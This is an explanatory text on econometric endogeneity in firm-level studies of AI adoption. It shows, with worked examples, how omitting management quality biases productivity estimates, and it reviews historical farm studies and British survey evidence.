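# Endogeneity in firm-level studies of AI adoption: omitted management quality, selection into adoption and the direction of bias

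## What a firm-level AI adoption study tries to measure

Firm-level studies of artificial intelligence (AI) compare companies that use AI with companies that do not, most often to find out whether it raises productivity. Firms choose whether to adopt AI rather than being assigned it at random, so adopters may already have had better managers, newer equipment or faster-growing markets. Economists call this correlation between a choice and the other causes of an outcome endogeneity. It can make AI look more or less useful than it is.

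### Productivity

Productivity is output per unit of input. The most common version, labour productivity, divides output by the number of workers or hours worked. It needs little data, which is why *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), a study of large listed American companies, relies on revenue per employee. But a firm can have high labour productivity just because each worker has more machinery. Total factor productivity (TFP) corrects for this because it is the part of output that measured labour, capital and other inputs do not account for.

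To separate TFP from the inputs, economists write down a production function, a formula that ties output to what goes into it. In the most widely used form, known as Cobb-Douglas, taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

log Y = log A + a log K + b log L + m log M

Here Y is output, K capital, L labour, and M materials and other purchased inputs. The weights a, b and m give the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of the corresponding input. The remainder, log A, is log TFP. Syverson's (2010) survey *What Determines Productivity?* describes TFP as a residual and therefore "in some ways a measure of our ignorance". A includes the effect of anything that lets a firm get more out of the same measured inputs, including good management and any AI that hasn't been counted as capital. Researchers can seldom separate these two effects because, as Syverson notes, production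 records rarely contain anything about managers.

The residual varies widely between plants. Within narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, Syverson found an average gap of 0.651 in log TFP between the plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles. Since e^0.651 is 1.92, the more productive plant makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs. These gaps also persist, and regressing a producer's TFP on its TFP one year earlier typically gives a coefficient of 0.6 to 0.8. An AI effect of, say, 0.05 is a thirteenth of the gap between those two plants, so even a modest difference in underlying productivity between adopters and non-adopters could outweigh it.

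Researchers usually see a firm's revenue but not the quantity it produces, so a firm that can charge more because it faces little competition will look more productive. This matters for AI, which firms often use in marketing and sales. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, based on a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, attributes the gains in labour productivity mainly to revenue-based TFP rather than more capital per worker, and links them closely to innovation and demand. Some of those gains may reflect higher prices or better products rather than more efficient production.

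### The usual regression

Most studies estimate some version of this equation:

yᵢₜ = α + β AIᵢₜ + δ Xᵢₜ + uᵢₜ

The outcome y is the log productivity of firm i in year t. AI equals 1 if the firm uses AI that year and 0 otherwise. X stands for control variables such as industry, size and age, and the error term u contains every other influence on productivity. Ordinary least squares (OLS) estimates α, β and δ by minimizing the sum of squared prediction errors. With no controls, the estimate of β is the average log productivity of adopters minus that of non-adopters.

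In pooled OLS, the researcher stacks all firms and years together and gives them one common intercept, α. Any permanent difference in performance between firms that the controls don't capture therefore goes into the error term, u.

A coefficient of 0.05 on AI means that adopters' productivity is about 5% higher than that of non-adopters with the same values of the controls (e^0.05 is 1.051). The coefficient is a difference in logs, so it is close to the percentage difference only when it is small. A coefficient of 0.30 corresponds to 35%.

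*Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2023) uses 2018 survey data on 5,851 firms in Germany, of which 409, or 7%, used AI. It regresses log sales on an AI indicator and the logs of employment, capital and materials. The AI coefficient therefore measures the gap in sales between AI users and non-users with equal inputs, which is a gap in TFP. AI users sold 13.9% more than non-users with the same inputs. The gap fell to between 5.5% and 5.7% after the study also controlled for the firm's age, research and development (R&D), new technology, software spending and industry.

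More than half of the first estimate disappeared when the researchers controlled for observed firm characteristics. The average AI user had 245 employees, against 84 for the average non-user, and half of the AI users did R&D continuously, against 19% of non-users. Economists worry about other differences between the two groups that the questionnaire did not record. In their general model, Czarnitzki and colleagues allow each firm its own lasting productivity level, but with a single year of data they had to set that level equal for all firms in their main regressions. A pooled regression over several years imposes the same restriction.

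### The same firm with and without AI

The researcher wants to know the causal effect of AI on a firm's productivity. Imbens and Rubin (2010), in *Causality*, a draft textbook chapter, define a causal effect as a comparison of two potential outcomes for the same unit (a person, an object or a firm) at the same moment. If y(1) is a firm's log productivity in 2026 if it uses AI and y(0) is the same measure if it does not, the effect of AI on that firm is y(1) − y(0). The firm either adopts AI or doesn't, so at most one of the two outcomes ever occurs.

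Comparing the firm before and after adoption doesn't solve this problem. The firm's productivity in 2023 is not its y(0) for 2026, because three years of new customers, new staff and changing prices would have affected it anyway. Only a simulation can provide both outcomes for the same firm in the same year. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) simulates firms and computes each one's outcome in every year with and without AI, holding all other shocks fixed. The true effect is therefore known exactly, so the paper can check methods against it. Adoption in the simulation also depends partly on a productivity shock that an outside observer would not see, which is roughly the situation researchers face with real firms.

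Researchers use non-adopters to estimate how adopters would have performed without AI. This works only if the two groups would have had the same average productivity without AI, at least among firms with the same values of the control variables. Imbens and Rubin add a stability assumption: one unit's treatment must not affect another unit's outcome, and the treatment must come in a single version. Both parts are doubtful for AI adoption. If an adopter takes customers from a rival that has no AI, the gap between them exceeds what the adopter gained. AI adoption also comes in many versions. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that a firm may have many AI applications at once, some bought and some built, for quite different purposes, so a firm-level estimate averages over all of them.

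### Endogeneity and its three sources

In terms of the regression, endogeneity is a correlation between the AI indicator and the error term u. Roberts and Whited (2011), in *Endogeneity in Empirical Corporate Finance*, trace it to three sources:

- **An omitted cause:** a trait missing from the data, such as management quality, influences both whether a firm adopts AI and how much it produces.
- **Reverse causality:** productivity itself affects the decision to adopt, for instance because a firm that is doing well has money to spend on AI.
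- **Measurement error:** the data class some adopters as non-adopters, or the other way round, so the recorded indicator differs from actual use.

The theory of production functions helps explain why omitted management is such a stubborn problem. In *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators*, Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer (2015) separate the factors that researchers can't observe into surprises that the firm can't foresee either, such as an unusual number of breakdowns, and things the firm knows or can predict when it chooses its inputs. Their first example of the second kind is managerial ability, which causes bias because it affects the firm's choice of inputs. Surprises cause little bias because the firm can't act on what it doesn't know. Their argument concerns labour and capital, for which economists have known of the problem since the 1940s, but it applies directly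 to the choice of AI.

Reverse causality can bias an estimate in either direction. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of US banks, notes that banks may adopt AI because they are already becoming more productive, which would inflate the measured effect. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* found that heavy adopters did not uniformly have higher revenue per employee. It suggests that, outside the technology sector, firms with less productive employees may find AI more attractive, which would hide a real gain. The raw comparison also fits the paper's other explanation, that the gains had not yet arrived.

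Roberts and Whited point out that researchers cannot test directly for endogeneity, because they cannot observe the error term and so cannot check whether it is correlated with adoption. The residuals from the fitted regression are no substitute, since OLS makes them uncorrelated with the regressors by construction, even if the true errors are correlated with them. A researcher can only use outside knowledge of how firms decide to argue whether the correlation exists, or find variation in adoption that firms did not choose.

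### Where the adoption data come from

Before any of these arguments can begin, someone has to decide which firms count as adopters. Researchers mostly draw on four kinds of data.

Official surveys ask firms directly whether they use AI, and the measured adoption rate depends heavily on the wording. Until October 2025, the US Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services. In November it changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", and measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The increase came from firms that were already using AI in marketing or administration and had answered the old question correctly. Estimates from other surveys vary even more. A Federal Reserve (2026) note cites a review of 16 US surveys that put work-related adoption between about 5% and 40%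 in mid-2024. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries and put adoption at 69%.

Job postings and employees' résumés offer an indirect measure of AI adoption. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) used them to track how much American firms invested in workers with AI skills. This method picks up firms that build their own systems, but will mostly miss those that buy a subscription and hire nobody with AI skills. The postings are also highly concentrated, with 1% of hiring firms accounting for almost 90% of AI-related postings in 2025, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed.

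Company filings and other corporate disclosures are public and easy to search, but companies write them with investors in mind. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that some AI datasets capture real activity while others capture investors' perceptions, and that the choice of dataset can change a study's conclusions.

Finally, platform records come from the companies that sell AI tools. They can document actual use better than any survey can, but each vendor's records cover only its own product, so a firm that uses a competitor's product may look like a non-adopter. Castellacci points out that such records include only firms that buy AI, while patents, another common source, identify only firms that develop it.

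These choices affect which firms are compared as well as the adoption rate. A study that counts patents compares inventive firms with everyone else, while one that counts any use of a chatbot compares most of the economy with the remaining firms that have held out. Adopters will therefore differ from non-adopters in different ways under each measure, and the bias may differ too.

### A running example

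A made-up population of firms, simple enough to work through by hand, makes the problem concrete. Half of the firms are well managed. Of these, 60% adopt AI; of the other half, 20% do. Good management raises log output per worker by 0.30, and AI raises it by 0.05, in every firm alike. Management was in place before AI arrived, the data record adoption correctly, and nothing else differs between firms. For 100 firms this gives four groups, with log output per worker counted from the level of a less well managed firm without AI:

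| Management | Uses AI | Number of firms | Log output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | 30 | 0.35 |
| Good | No | 20 | 0.30 |
| Less good | Yes | 10 | 0.05 |
| Less good | No | 40 | 0.00 |

The true effect is 0.05 for every firm, because any firm's output per worker would change by that much if it adopted AI and kept the same management. A researcher with ordinary data sees the second and fourth columns but not the first.

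The AI effect is in the range of the German estimates with controls. The management effect of 0.30 is on the high side, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. In work that Syverson reviews, Bloom and Van Reenen scored the management practices of more than 700 firms, and moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the scores was associated with a TFP difference of only 3.2% to 7.5%. The real difference is probably larger, because interview scores are a noisy measure of management quality, but 0.30 is still a generous figure.

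### Why the sign of the bias matters

In practice nobody knows the numbers in that table, so a researcher can rarely say how large the bias is. Researchers can sometimes work out its direction, because it depends on whether the omitted trait raises or lowers output and whether firms with more of it adopt AI more or less often. Knowing the direction makes the estimate a bound on the true average effect. Leaving aside sampling error, the true effect is at most the estimate if the bias is upward and at least the estimate if it is downward.

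The German estimate of about 5.5% would be an upper bound if well-run firms are more likely to adopt AI and the controls fail to capture how well they are run. But Czarnitzki and colleagues also point out that their control for software spending may include some spending on AI, which would make the estimate too low. Because these biases work in opposite directions, the estimate can't be treated as an upper or lower bound without an argument that one bias is larger.

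When such an argument succeeds, the bound can be nearly as useful as the exact number. An industry association that would recommend AI only if it raised its members' productivity by 8% on average can decide against recommending it if a credible upper bound is 5.5%. If the association needed only a 3% increase, a credible lower bound of at least 3% would be enough to recommend it.

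## How omitting management quality biases the estimate, and in which direction

When a researcher leaves management quality out of a productivity regression, part of its effect ends up in the AI coefficient. A few lines of algebra show how much, and whether the estimate is too high or too low.

### The formula

Suppose that log productivity depends on AI and on management quality, M:

y = α + β AI + γ M + e

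Here β is the true effect of AI, γ is the effect of raising M by one unit, and e is everything else, assumed for now to be uncorrelated with AI. The researcher has no data on M and regresses y on AI alone, so the error term u is γM + e.

With a single regressor, the OLS estimate is the covariance of AI and y (a measure of how closely the two move together) divided by the variance of AI. Substituting the true equation for y gives

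Cov(AI, y) / Var(AI) = β + γ Cov(AI, M) / Var(AI) + Cov(AI, e) / Var(AI)

The constant α drops out because it never varies, and Cov(AI, e) is zero by assumption. So in a large sample

estimate → β + γ × Cov(AI, M) / Var(AI)

Everything after β is omitted-variable bias. The ratio is the slope from a regression of M on AI. Because AI is either 0 or 1, that slope is the average M of adopters minus the average M of non-adopters. The bias is therefore the effect of management on output multiplied by the difference in average management quality between the two groups.

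Griliches (1977), in *Estimating the Returns to Schooling*, applies the same formula to wages, where people with more schooling may have been abler to begin with. The data include IQ scores, so the bias from omitting them can be measured. Among 1,362 young American men, a further year of schooling was associated with log wages 0.022 higher at a given age. Adding IQ to the regression lowered this figure to 0.014, so omitting it had biased the estimate upward by 0.008. Each IQ point was associated with log wages 0.0023 higher, so men with one more year of schooling must have scored about 3.5 points higher (0.0023 × 3.5 ≈ 0.008).

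With control variables in the regression, the formula keeps its shape, but the part of AI that the controls don't explain takes the place of AI. To find that part, regress AI on the controls and keep the residual, AI*. It is large for a small bakery that uses AI and close to zero for a big software company that does, since the controls would have predicted adoption there anyway. The estimate now tends to

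β + γ × Cov(AI*, M) / Var(AI*)

provided that e is uncorrelated with the controls too. It no longer matters whether adopters are better managed than non-adopters in general, only whether they are better managed than non-adopters with the same controls.

### The running example

In the made-up population of 100 firms, 40 use AI, and 30 of those (75%) are well managed. Of the 60 firms without AI, 20 (33%) are well managed. The difference between these shares is 0.417. Good management raises log output per worker by 0.30, so omitting it biases the estimated effect of AI upward by 0.30 × 0.417 = 0.125. The true effect is 0.05, so the estimate is 0.175.

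The group averages confirm this:

- Adopters: (30 × 0.35 + 10 × 0.05) / 40 = 0.275
- Non-adopters: (20 × 0.30 + 40 × 0.00) / 60 = 0.100

The difference is 0.175, so the regression estimate is a 19% increase in output per worker, although AI raises it by only about 5% in every firm. More data wouldn't remove this bias. With 10,000 firms in the same proportions, the estimate would still be 0.175, and only the confidence interval would narrow.

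The bias term does not include the true effect of AI, so the bias is 0.125 whether that effect is positive, zero or negative. If AI lowers log output per worker by 0.05, perhaps because employees spend more time checking its work than it saves them, the estimate is −0.05 + 0.125 = +0.075. The researcher would report that AI raises output per worker by about 8%, although the true effect is a decrease of about 5%.

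"Biased upward" therefore means too high on the number line, which isn't the same as too far from zero:

| True effect | Bias | Estimate | What the researcher gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.125 | 0.175 | The gain looks too large |
| −0.05 | +0.125 | 0.075 | A loss looks like a gain |
| −0.20 | +0.125 | −0.075 | The loss looks too small |

A study with upward bias overstates the effect of AI only if AI raises productivity. Random errors in the adoption data cause a different bias, attenuation, which pulls the estimate towards zero, so its direction depends on the sign of the true effect.

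Expressing the bias as a percentage and applying it to another study is also risky. When Griliches controlled for work experience instead of age, the schooling coefficient was 0.065 without IQ and 0.059 with it. The bias of 0.006 was close to the 0.008 found when controlling for age, but it was 9% of the estimate rather than 36%. In the German survey of AI users, controls removed more than half of the raw gap, but that doesn't justify halving the estimates in other studies.

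### The sign rule

The direction of the bias depends only on the signs of γ and the management gap. The usual argument has two premises:

1. Better management raises output.
2. Better-managed firms are more likely to adopt AI than other firms with the same controls.

The estimate is too high if better management improves the outcome and better-managed firms are more likely to adopt AI. Griliches lists the same two conditions for ability and schooling and adds a third, that ability is the only omitted variable and the usual least-squares assumptions otherwise hold. Arguments about the direction of bias often leave this third condition unstated, although it is probably the hardest to defend.

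If one of the two numbered premises is false and the relationship runs the other way, the bias changes direction. If both are, it is upward again. The same reasoning works for any omitted trait:

| Effect of the trait on output | The trait is more common among | Bias | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it | Adopters | Upward | A parts maker logs every machine stoppage. This keeps output high, and the logs make an AI forecasting tool easy to install. |
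| Raises it | Non-adopters | Downward | A well-run warehouse has little to gain from AI and would lose a lot of output while changing systems, so it waits. Its disorganised rival buys the tool. |
| Lowers it | Adopters | Downward | A chief executive chases every new technology. The firm adopts AI early, but constant reorganisation holds output back. |
| Lowers it | Non-adopters | Upward | An owner insists on approving every purchase. Orders go out late, and the request for an AI tool sits on the owner's desk. |

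The examples of the parts maker and the slow owner are more similar than they appear, because the owner's trait can also be defined as "willingness to delegate", which raises output and is more common among adopters. Redefining a trait as its opposite reverses the signs of both its effect on output and its correlation with adoption. The product of the two doesn't change, so the direction of the bias stays the same.

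When management quality has a fixed definition, such as a score for structured management practices, more of it might not raise output. *Management Practice in Production* (Triebs and Kumbhakar, 2012) describes a "contingency" theory of management, in which the value of a practice depends on the firm. Even a supposedly better practice that costs nothing can lower output in a firm that it doesn't suit. Monthly output targets, for instance, may help an assembly plant but hurt a research laboratory. *Management in production* (Triebs and Kumbhakar, 2018), a later study of medium-sized manufacturers in 17 countries, found that productivity mostly rises with the management score. The premise that better management raises output therefore looks fairly safe, at least for manufacturing.

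The premise about adoption is easier to doubt. Griliches points out that the bias from omitting ability need not be positive when people choose their schooling to their own advantage, although it once seemed clear that abler people stay in school longer. An abler person gives up more earnings by staying in school, much as the well-run warehouse gives up more output by stopping to change systems. When Griliches allowed for errors in the schooling data and for schooling to be correlated with the error term, the evidence for a significant upward ability bias disappeared, and the bias may even have been downward.

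### Management bias on farms

The argument about omitted management goes back, for labour and capital, to Marschak and Andrews's *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production* (1944). They interpreted the error term of a production function as the firm's technical efficiency, which depends on technical knowledge and on "the will, effort and luck" of the entrepreneur (quoted in Zellner, Kmenta and Dreze). If entrepreneurs also choose their inputs to maximize profit, one who gets more out of each worker will hire more workers. Gandhi, Navarro and Rivers note that economists now call the result "transmission bias", because the firm's productivity is transmitted to its choice of inputs.

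A one-input model in Mundlak's *Production and Supply* (1998) shows how strong the effect can be. Let log output be y = bx + m, where x is log labour, b is the weight on labour and m is management, which the firm knows and the researcher doesn't. All firms face the same wage and output price, and each hires until the wage equals the revenue from one more worker. In logs, this condition gives x = m/(1 − b) plus a constant.

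If b = 0.8 and two firms' management differs by 0.10, the better-run firm uses 0.10/0.2 = 0.50 more log units of labour. Its log output is also higher by 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.50. When management is the only thing that differs between firms, log output and log labour always differ by the same amount, so OLS gives a coefficient of 1 on labour whatever the true weight is.

In a 1957 paper on specification bias, the error that comes from estimating the wrong equation, Griliches assumed a true equation that includes management and worked out how omitting it changes the other coefficients. According to Nerlove's memoir *Zvi Griliches*, the framework came from lectures that the econometrician Hans Theil gave in 1954–55. As Timmer (1970) summarizes the result in *On Measuring Technical Efficiency*, the coefficients are too high for inputs that are positively related to management and too low for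 inputs that are negatively related to it. Unlike the argument from profit maximization, this rule doesn't require a theory of how firms make their choices, which makes it useful for studying AI, where there is no agreed theory of adoption.

Timmer also illustrates the problem with a graph of output against inputs, in which good and bad managers have parallel lines and the good managers' line is higher. The bad manager uses few inputs and the good manager many, so the researcher sees one point at the lower left and one at the upper right. A line through the two points is steeper than either manager's own line.

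Mundlak's 1961 study of "management bias" tested this on family farms in Israel. Mundlak assumed that each farm's management stayed the same from year to year, so that a separate intercept for each farm (now known as firm fixed effects) would absorb it. Mundlak later recalled that the weights on the inputs (their elasticities) added up to roughly 1 under OLS and roughly 0.8 with the farm intercepts, and interpreted the 0.2 difference as management's contribution. The drop is consistent with the one-input model, but it doesn't prove that management was responsible, because a farm's intercept also absorbs its soil and climate. Mundlak doubted that these were the main explanation, since factories show similar lasting differences.

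This overturned a guess made in 1944 by the economists Tintner and Brownlee. They had left management out of a production function for Iowa farms because they had no satisfactory way to measure it. The elasticities of the other inputs added up to 0.99, and they supposed that including management would raise the total. They didn't consider that the coefficients on land, labour and equipment might already contain some of management's effect.

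Mundlak's method needs several years of data, but Massell (1967), in *Elimination of Management Bias from Production Functions Fitted to Cross-Section Data*, used only one. The peasant farms he studied, in what was then Rhodesia, each grew several crops, so he could compare crops on the same farm instead of comparing the same farm across years. This removes management bias only if a farmer manages all the crops equally well.

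All of this work was about quantities of inputs. Jones (1978), in *Turnips, the Seventh Day Adventist Principle, and Management Bias*, asks a question closer to that of AI adoption: why some farmers take up new methods. In one district of Zambia, Jehovah's Witnesses were prominent among the innovators. More than 20% of the men among them were in the wealthiest group on each of two scales, compared with 7% and 4% of other men. The church may have made its members better farmers, but Jones thought it at least possible that ambitious and able people had joined because it freed them from customs that stood in their way. Anyone who compares firms with and without AI has to choose between the same two kinds of explanation.

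Theory supports the premise that better managers use more of ordinary inputs. Timmer shows that if management multiplies the output of a Cobb-Douglas function, a better manager who maximizes profit must use more of every input, though he considers this too strong to be realistic. Whether better-managed firms also adopt more AI has to be tested empirically, because a firm can't always buy AI in small additional amounts as it buys labour, and some AI tools do what a good manager already does, such as scheduling or spotting waste.

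### Several omitted traits

Management is unlikely to be the only trait missing from the data. When there are several, the total bias is the sum of one term for each:

bias = γ₁ × gap₁ + γ₂ × gap₂ + …

Each gap is the difference in that trait between adopters and non-adopters, given the controls. If all the terms have the same sign, the total has that sign too. If they don't, the researcher also needs to know their sizes, because the signs alone don't determine the direction of the total.

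Suppose that in the running example some firms also sell into shrinking markets, which lowers their log output per worker by 0.40. These firms turn to AI to cut costs, so they make up 60% of adopters and 20% of non-adopters. This adds a bias of −0.40 × (0.60 − 0.20) = −0.16 to the +0.125 from management. The total bias is −0.035, so the estimate is 0.015, below the true effect of 0.05. Someone who considered only management would wrongly call 0.015 an upper bound on the true effect.

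Now suppose the researcher measures management perfectly and controls for it. If, among both adopters and non-adopters, shrinking markets are equally common for well-managed firms and other firms, the whole −0.16 remains and the estimate drops to −0.11. Adding a variable that clearly belongs in the regression moves the estimate further from the truth, because the two biases had been partly cancelling each other out.

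### A relationship that changes sign with the controls

The sign rule depends on how management and adoption are related given the controls, but people usually defend it by describing how they are related in general. These can have opposite signs. Take 200 new made-up firms, half of them large and half small:

| Size | Uses AI | Number of firms | Share well managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | 80 | 70% |
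| Large | No | 20 | 90% |
| Small | Yes | 20 | 10% |
| Small | No | 80 | 30% |

Overall, 58 of the 100 adopters are well managed, against 42 of the 100 non-adopters, a gap of 16 percentage points. But within each size group, large and small, adopters are 20 percentage points less likely to be well managed than non-adopters. The overall gap is positive only because large firms are both better managed and more likely to use AI.

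In the running example, the effect of management is 0.30 and the effect of AI is 0.05. Suppose size has no effect of its own. Without a control for size, the bias is 0.30 × 0.16 = +0.048 and the estimate is 0.098. With the control, the bias is 0.30 × (−0.20) = −0.06 and the estimate is −0.01. Almost every firm-level study controls for size, and here the control turns the estimate from an upper bound into a lower bound. Even an accurate chart showing that well-managed firms use more AI would suggest the wrong direction of bias for the regression with the control. The relevant comparison is between firms of the same size, and also of the same industry and age if the regression controls for those.

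### Bias that arrives through capital

Firms choose the labour, capital and materials that a production function controls for, and well-managed firms choose them differently. This can bias the AI coefficient even if management has no direct connection with adoption.

Levinsohn and Petrin (2003), in *Estimating Production Functions Using Inputs to Control for Unobservables*, show how this works with two inputs. When a firm's productivity rises, it can hire workers quickly but can't change its capital so fast. There are three cases:

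- **Only labour responds, and capital is unrelated to labour.** The labour coefficient is too high and the capital coefficient is right.
- **Only labour responds, but firms with more labour also have more capital.** The capital coefficient is now too low, although capital has no correlation with the productivity shock.
- **Both respond, but labour more strongly.** The labour coefficient is usually too high and the capital coefficient too low.

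In short panels, they think, the cases in which labour and capital move together are the most relevant.

The same reasoning applies with capital in place of labour and AI in place of capital. Suppose well-managed firms invest more in equipment but are no more likely than others to use AI, and firms with more equipment are more likely to use AI. The AI coefficient will be too low, because controlling for capital creates a negative relationship between AI and management that wasn't there before. A firm may have a lot of equipment because it is well run, or because it has a rich parent company that also pays for AI. Among firms with the same amount of equipment, those with AI are more likely to have the rich parent and less likely to be well run.

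If capital is the only control and better management raises output, the direction of the bias is the sign of

r(AI, M) − r(AI, K) × r(K, M)

where r is the correlation between two variables and K is capital. In the running example r(AI, M) is 0.41. If the correlation of capital with AI were 0.5 and its correlation with management 0.6, their product would be 0.30, and the bias would still be upward. But if the correlation between AI and management were only 0.20, the bias would be downward, even though better-managed firms adopt more AI.

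Errors in the capital data can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Levinsohn and Petrin note that when capital and labour move together, random error in measuring capital lowers capital's estimated coefficient, and some of capital's output is wrongly attributed to labour. If AI users have more capital than the data show, some of the output from that capital may be attributed to AI instead.

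Levinsohn and Petrin conclude that the direction of the biases generally can't be determined when there are several inputs, each correlated with management and with the others. The German regression had three inputs besides AI: employment, capital and materials. To call its estimate an upper bound, one has to argue that AI users are better run than other firms with the same amounts of those three inputs, not just better run on average.

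## Whether better-managed firms adopt more AI

The usual argument for upward bias rests on the claims that better management raises productivity and that better-managed firms adopt more AI. The first claim has strong support, some of it experimental. The evidence for the second is newer and comes from surveys, most of them from 2023 or later.

### How researchers score management

A management score mostly measures how many structured practices a firm uses. The US Census Bureau's Management and Organizational Practices Survey asks factories 16 questions about monitoring, targets and incentives. One question asks how often the factory tracks its performance indicators, with answers from "never" to "hourly or more frequently". Another asks whether it promotes managers for their performance and ability or for other reasons, such as tenure or family connections. Each answer earns between 0 and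 1 point, and the factory's score is the simple average.

Management scores vary a lot across plants. In *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019) report an average of 0.615, with 18% of plants scoring at least 0.75 and 27% scoring below 0.5. About 40% of the variation is between plants in the same firm, so a single score for a large company can obscure differences between its well-run and badly run plants.

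More structured practices score higher, although a given practice may not suit every plant. The questions also don't cover whether managers chose the right products or markets. The score is therefore a partial and somewhat noisy measure of how well a firm is run.

### Management and productivity

The best evidence that management raises productivity comes from an experiment in India. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants and compared them with control plants. Because the full consulting was assigned at random, any later difference in productivity shouldn't reflect abler owners or better markets, except by chance.

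In the experiment described in *Management practices and productivity in India* (Bloom and Patnaik, 2018), a large international consulting firm spent one month in every plant, checking it against a list of 38 practices. The control plants got only this diagnosis, while the treatment plants got four more months of intensive help putting the recommendations into practice. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the extra help beyond what a plant could achieve with the diagnosis alone. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's trial database, firms that received only the diagnosis typically didn't take up the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings.

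Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17% within a year. Quality defects fell by about a third and inventory by about a sixth. Within three years the treated firms had opened more plants. Eight years after the consulting ended, the treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still performed significantly better than the control plants.

A 17% gain is 0.157 in logs, about half of the 0.30 assumed for good management in the running example. The trial covered only 17 firms, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, and they had a lot of room to improve. Tariffs and a lack of outside finance for new entrants had protected them from competition. The same consulting would probably do less for a factory that already holds daily meetings and tracks its defects.

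The US survey is much larger, though not experimental. It covered more than 35,000 manufacturing plants in each of 2010 and 2015, and the law required them to respond. Bloom and colleagues found that the difference in management scores between the 10th and 90th percentiles could account for about 22% of the corresponding gap in productivity. That is about as much as R&D and almost twice as much as information technology. Syverson reported a gap of 0.651 in log TFP for US manufacturing, and 22% of that is about 0.14, which is close to the Indian result.

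Comparing plants has the same weakness as comparing AI users with non-users, since well-managed plants may have other advantages. But the relationship also holds between plants of the same firm and within plants over time. Plants that took up more structured practices between the two surveys also improved their performance, whereas earlier studies had often found that the association disappeared when they followed the same firms over time. The results within firms and plants, together with the Indian experiment, make it hard to argue that management has no effect on productivity, or a negative one, at least in manufacturing.

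### Management and AI adoption in Britain

The most direct test of whether better-managed firms adopt more AI uses the UK's Management and Expectations Survey, run by the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Its management score also runs from 0 to 1 and covers continuous improvement, key performance indicators (KPIs), targets, and employment practices. In *More than just plug and play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared firms' 2020 scores with whether they used AI in 2023.

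The survey covers private firms with at least 10 employees, outside agriculture and finance. Of the 7,525 firms that appeared in both years and answered the questions about technology, 8.6% used AI in their processes or methods. Half said AI was "not applicable" to their business. The main analysis excludes those firms, along with firms that were only testing AI or didn't know. It compares AI users with firms that considered AI applicable but hadn't tried it. The resulting sample has 1,292 firms, roughly a third of which use AI.

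Among firms of similar size, age, industry, region and labour productivity, those with a management score 0.1 higher were 2.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. The researchers also matched firms in the top half of the scores with similar firms in the bottom half. About 28% of the low scorers used AI, and the high scorers were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to do so, depending on the matching method. Slides for *More than Just Plug & Play*, a September 2026 presentation of the same study, give slightly larger regression estimates.

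The association is clear, but it explains little about who adopts. Management, productivity, size, industry, age and region together account for only about 2% of the variation in AI use in this sample. Other traits that the data don't record could explain much of the rest.

Coyle and colleagues then ran the same regression for four other technologies. Management predicted the use of cloud computing, though less strongly, and did not predict the use of robotics, specialised software or specialised equipment. They treat this as a check against omitted variables: if the score were only a sign of a generally good firm, it should predict every technology. But the result depends on leaving out the firms that answered "not applicable". The study's appendix counts these firms as non-users instead, and the contrast mostly disappears:

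| Technology | Association with management score, "not applicable" firms left out | Association when they count as non-users |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.263 | 0.206 |
| Cloud computing | 0.115 | 0.299 |
| Specialised software | 0.008 | 0.299 |
| Specialised equipment | 0.023 | 0.163 |
| Robotics | −0.018 | 0.065 |

Each number is the increase in the probability of use when the score rises from 0 to 1. All five in the right-hand column are statistically significant at the 10% level or better.

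One reason for the difference is that the comparison includes few non-users of the older technologies. Among firms that either used specialised software or considered it applicable but hadn't tried it, 93% used it, so there was little variation in adoption for the management score to predict. Another reason is that "not applicable" may itself be a management judgement. A badly run firm might not see what it could do with AI, and excluding it from the comparison removes one of the ways management affects adoption.

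The right-hand column is usually the relevant one for bias in productivity studies, because most of these studies count every firm without AI as a non-adopter. The association with AI is positive in both columns, so the argument about the direction of bias holds with either. It is much less certain that management matters for AI in a way that it doesn't for other technologies.

These findings describe early adopters. By 2025, AI use had reached 24% among firms with fewer than 10 employees and 44% among those with 250 or more in another ONS survey, according to the slides. If AI becomes as common as cloud computing, management scores may predict AI use about as weakly as they now predict cloud use among firms that consider the cloud relevant.

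### Which practices matter

The four parts of the British score don't predict AI use equally well. In separate regressions, the association with AI use was 0.165 for targets and 0.219 for KPIs, although the KPI estimate was less precise. The associations for continuous improvement (0.096) and employment practices (0.083) were not statistically significant.

Coyle and colleagues suggest that a firm that already measures its performance can more easily judge whether an AI tool is working. It may also have more data to feed into the tool. When they controlled for how many kinds of data analysis the firm used, the association for targets fell only to 0.136 and stayed significant, while the association for KPIs fell to 0.137 and was no longer significant. They also suggest that firms that monitor their staff closely may want AI for more monitoring.

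When the regression uses management scores from 2023 instead of 2020 and includes all four parts together, the coefficient on employment practices is negative. Among firms with equally good targets, KPIs and continuous improvement, those with more structured promotion, training and handling of poor performers were slightly less likely to use AI. The British data therefore support upward bias if the omitted trait is setting clear targets, but give no clear support for it if the trait is promoting people on merit, in which case the bias could even be downward.

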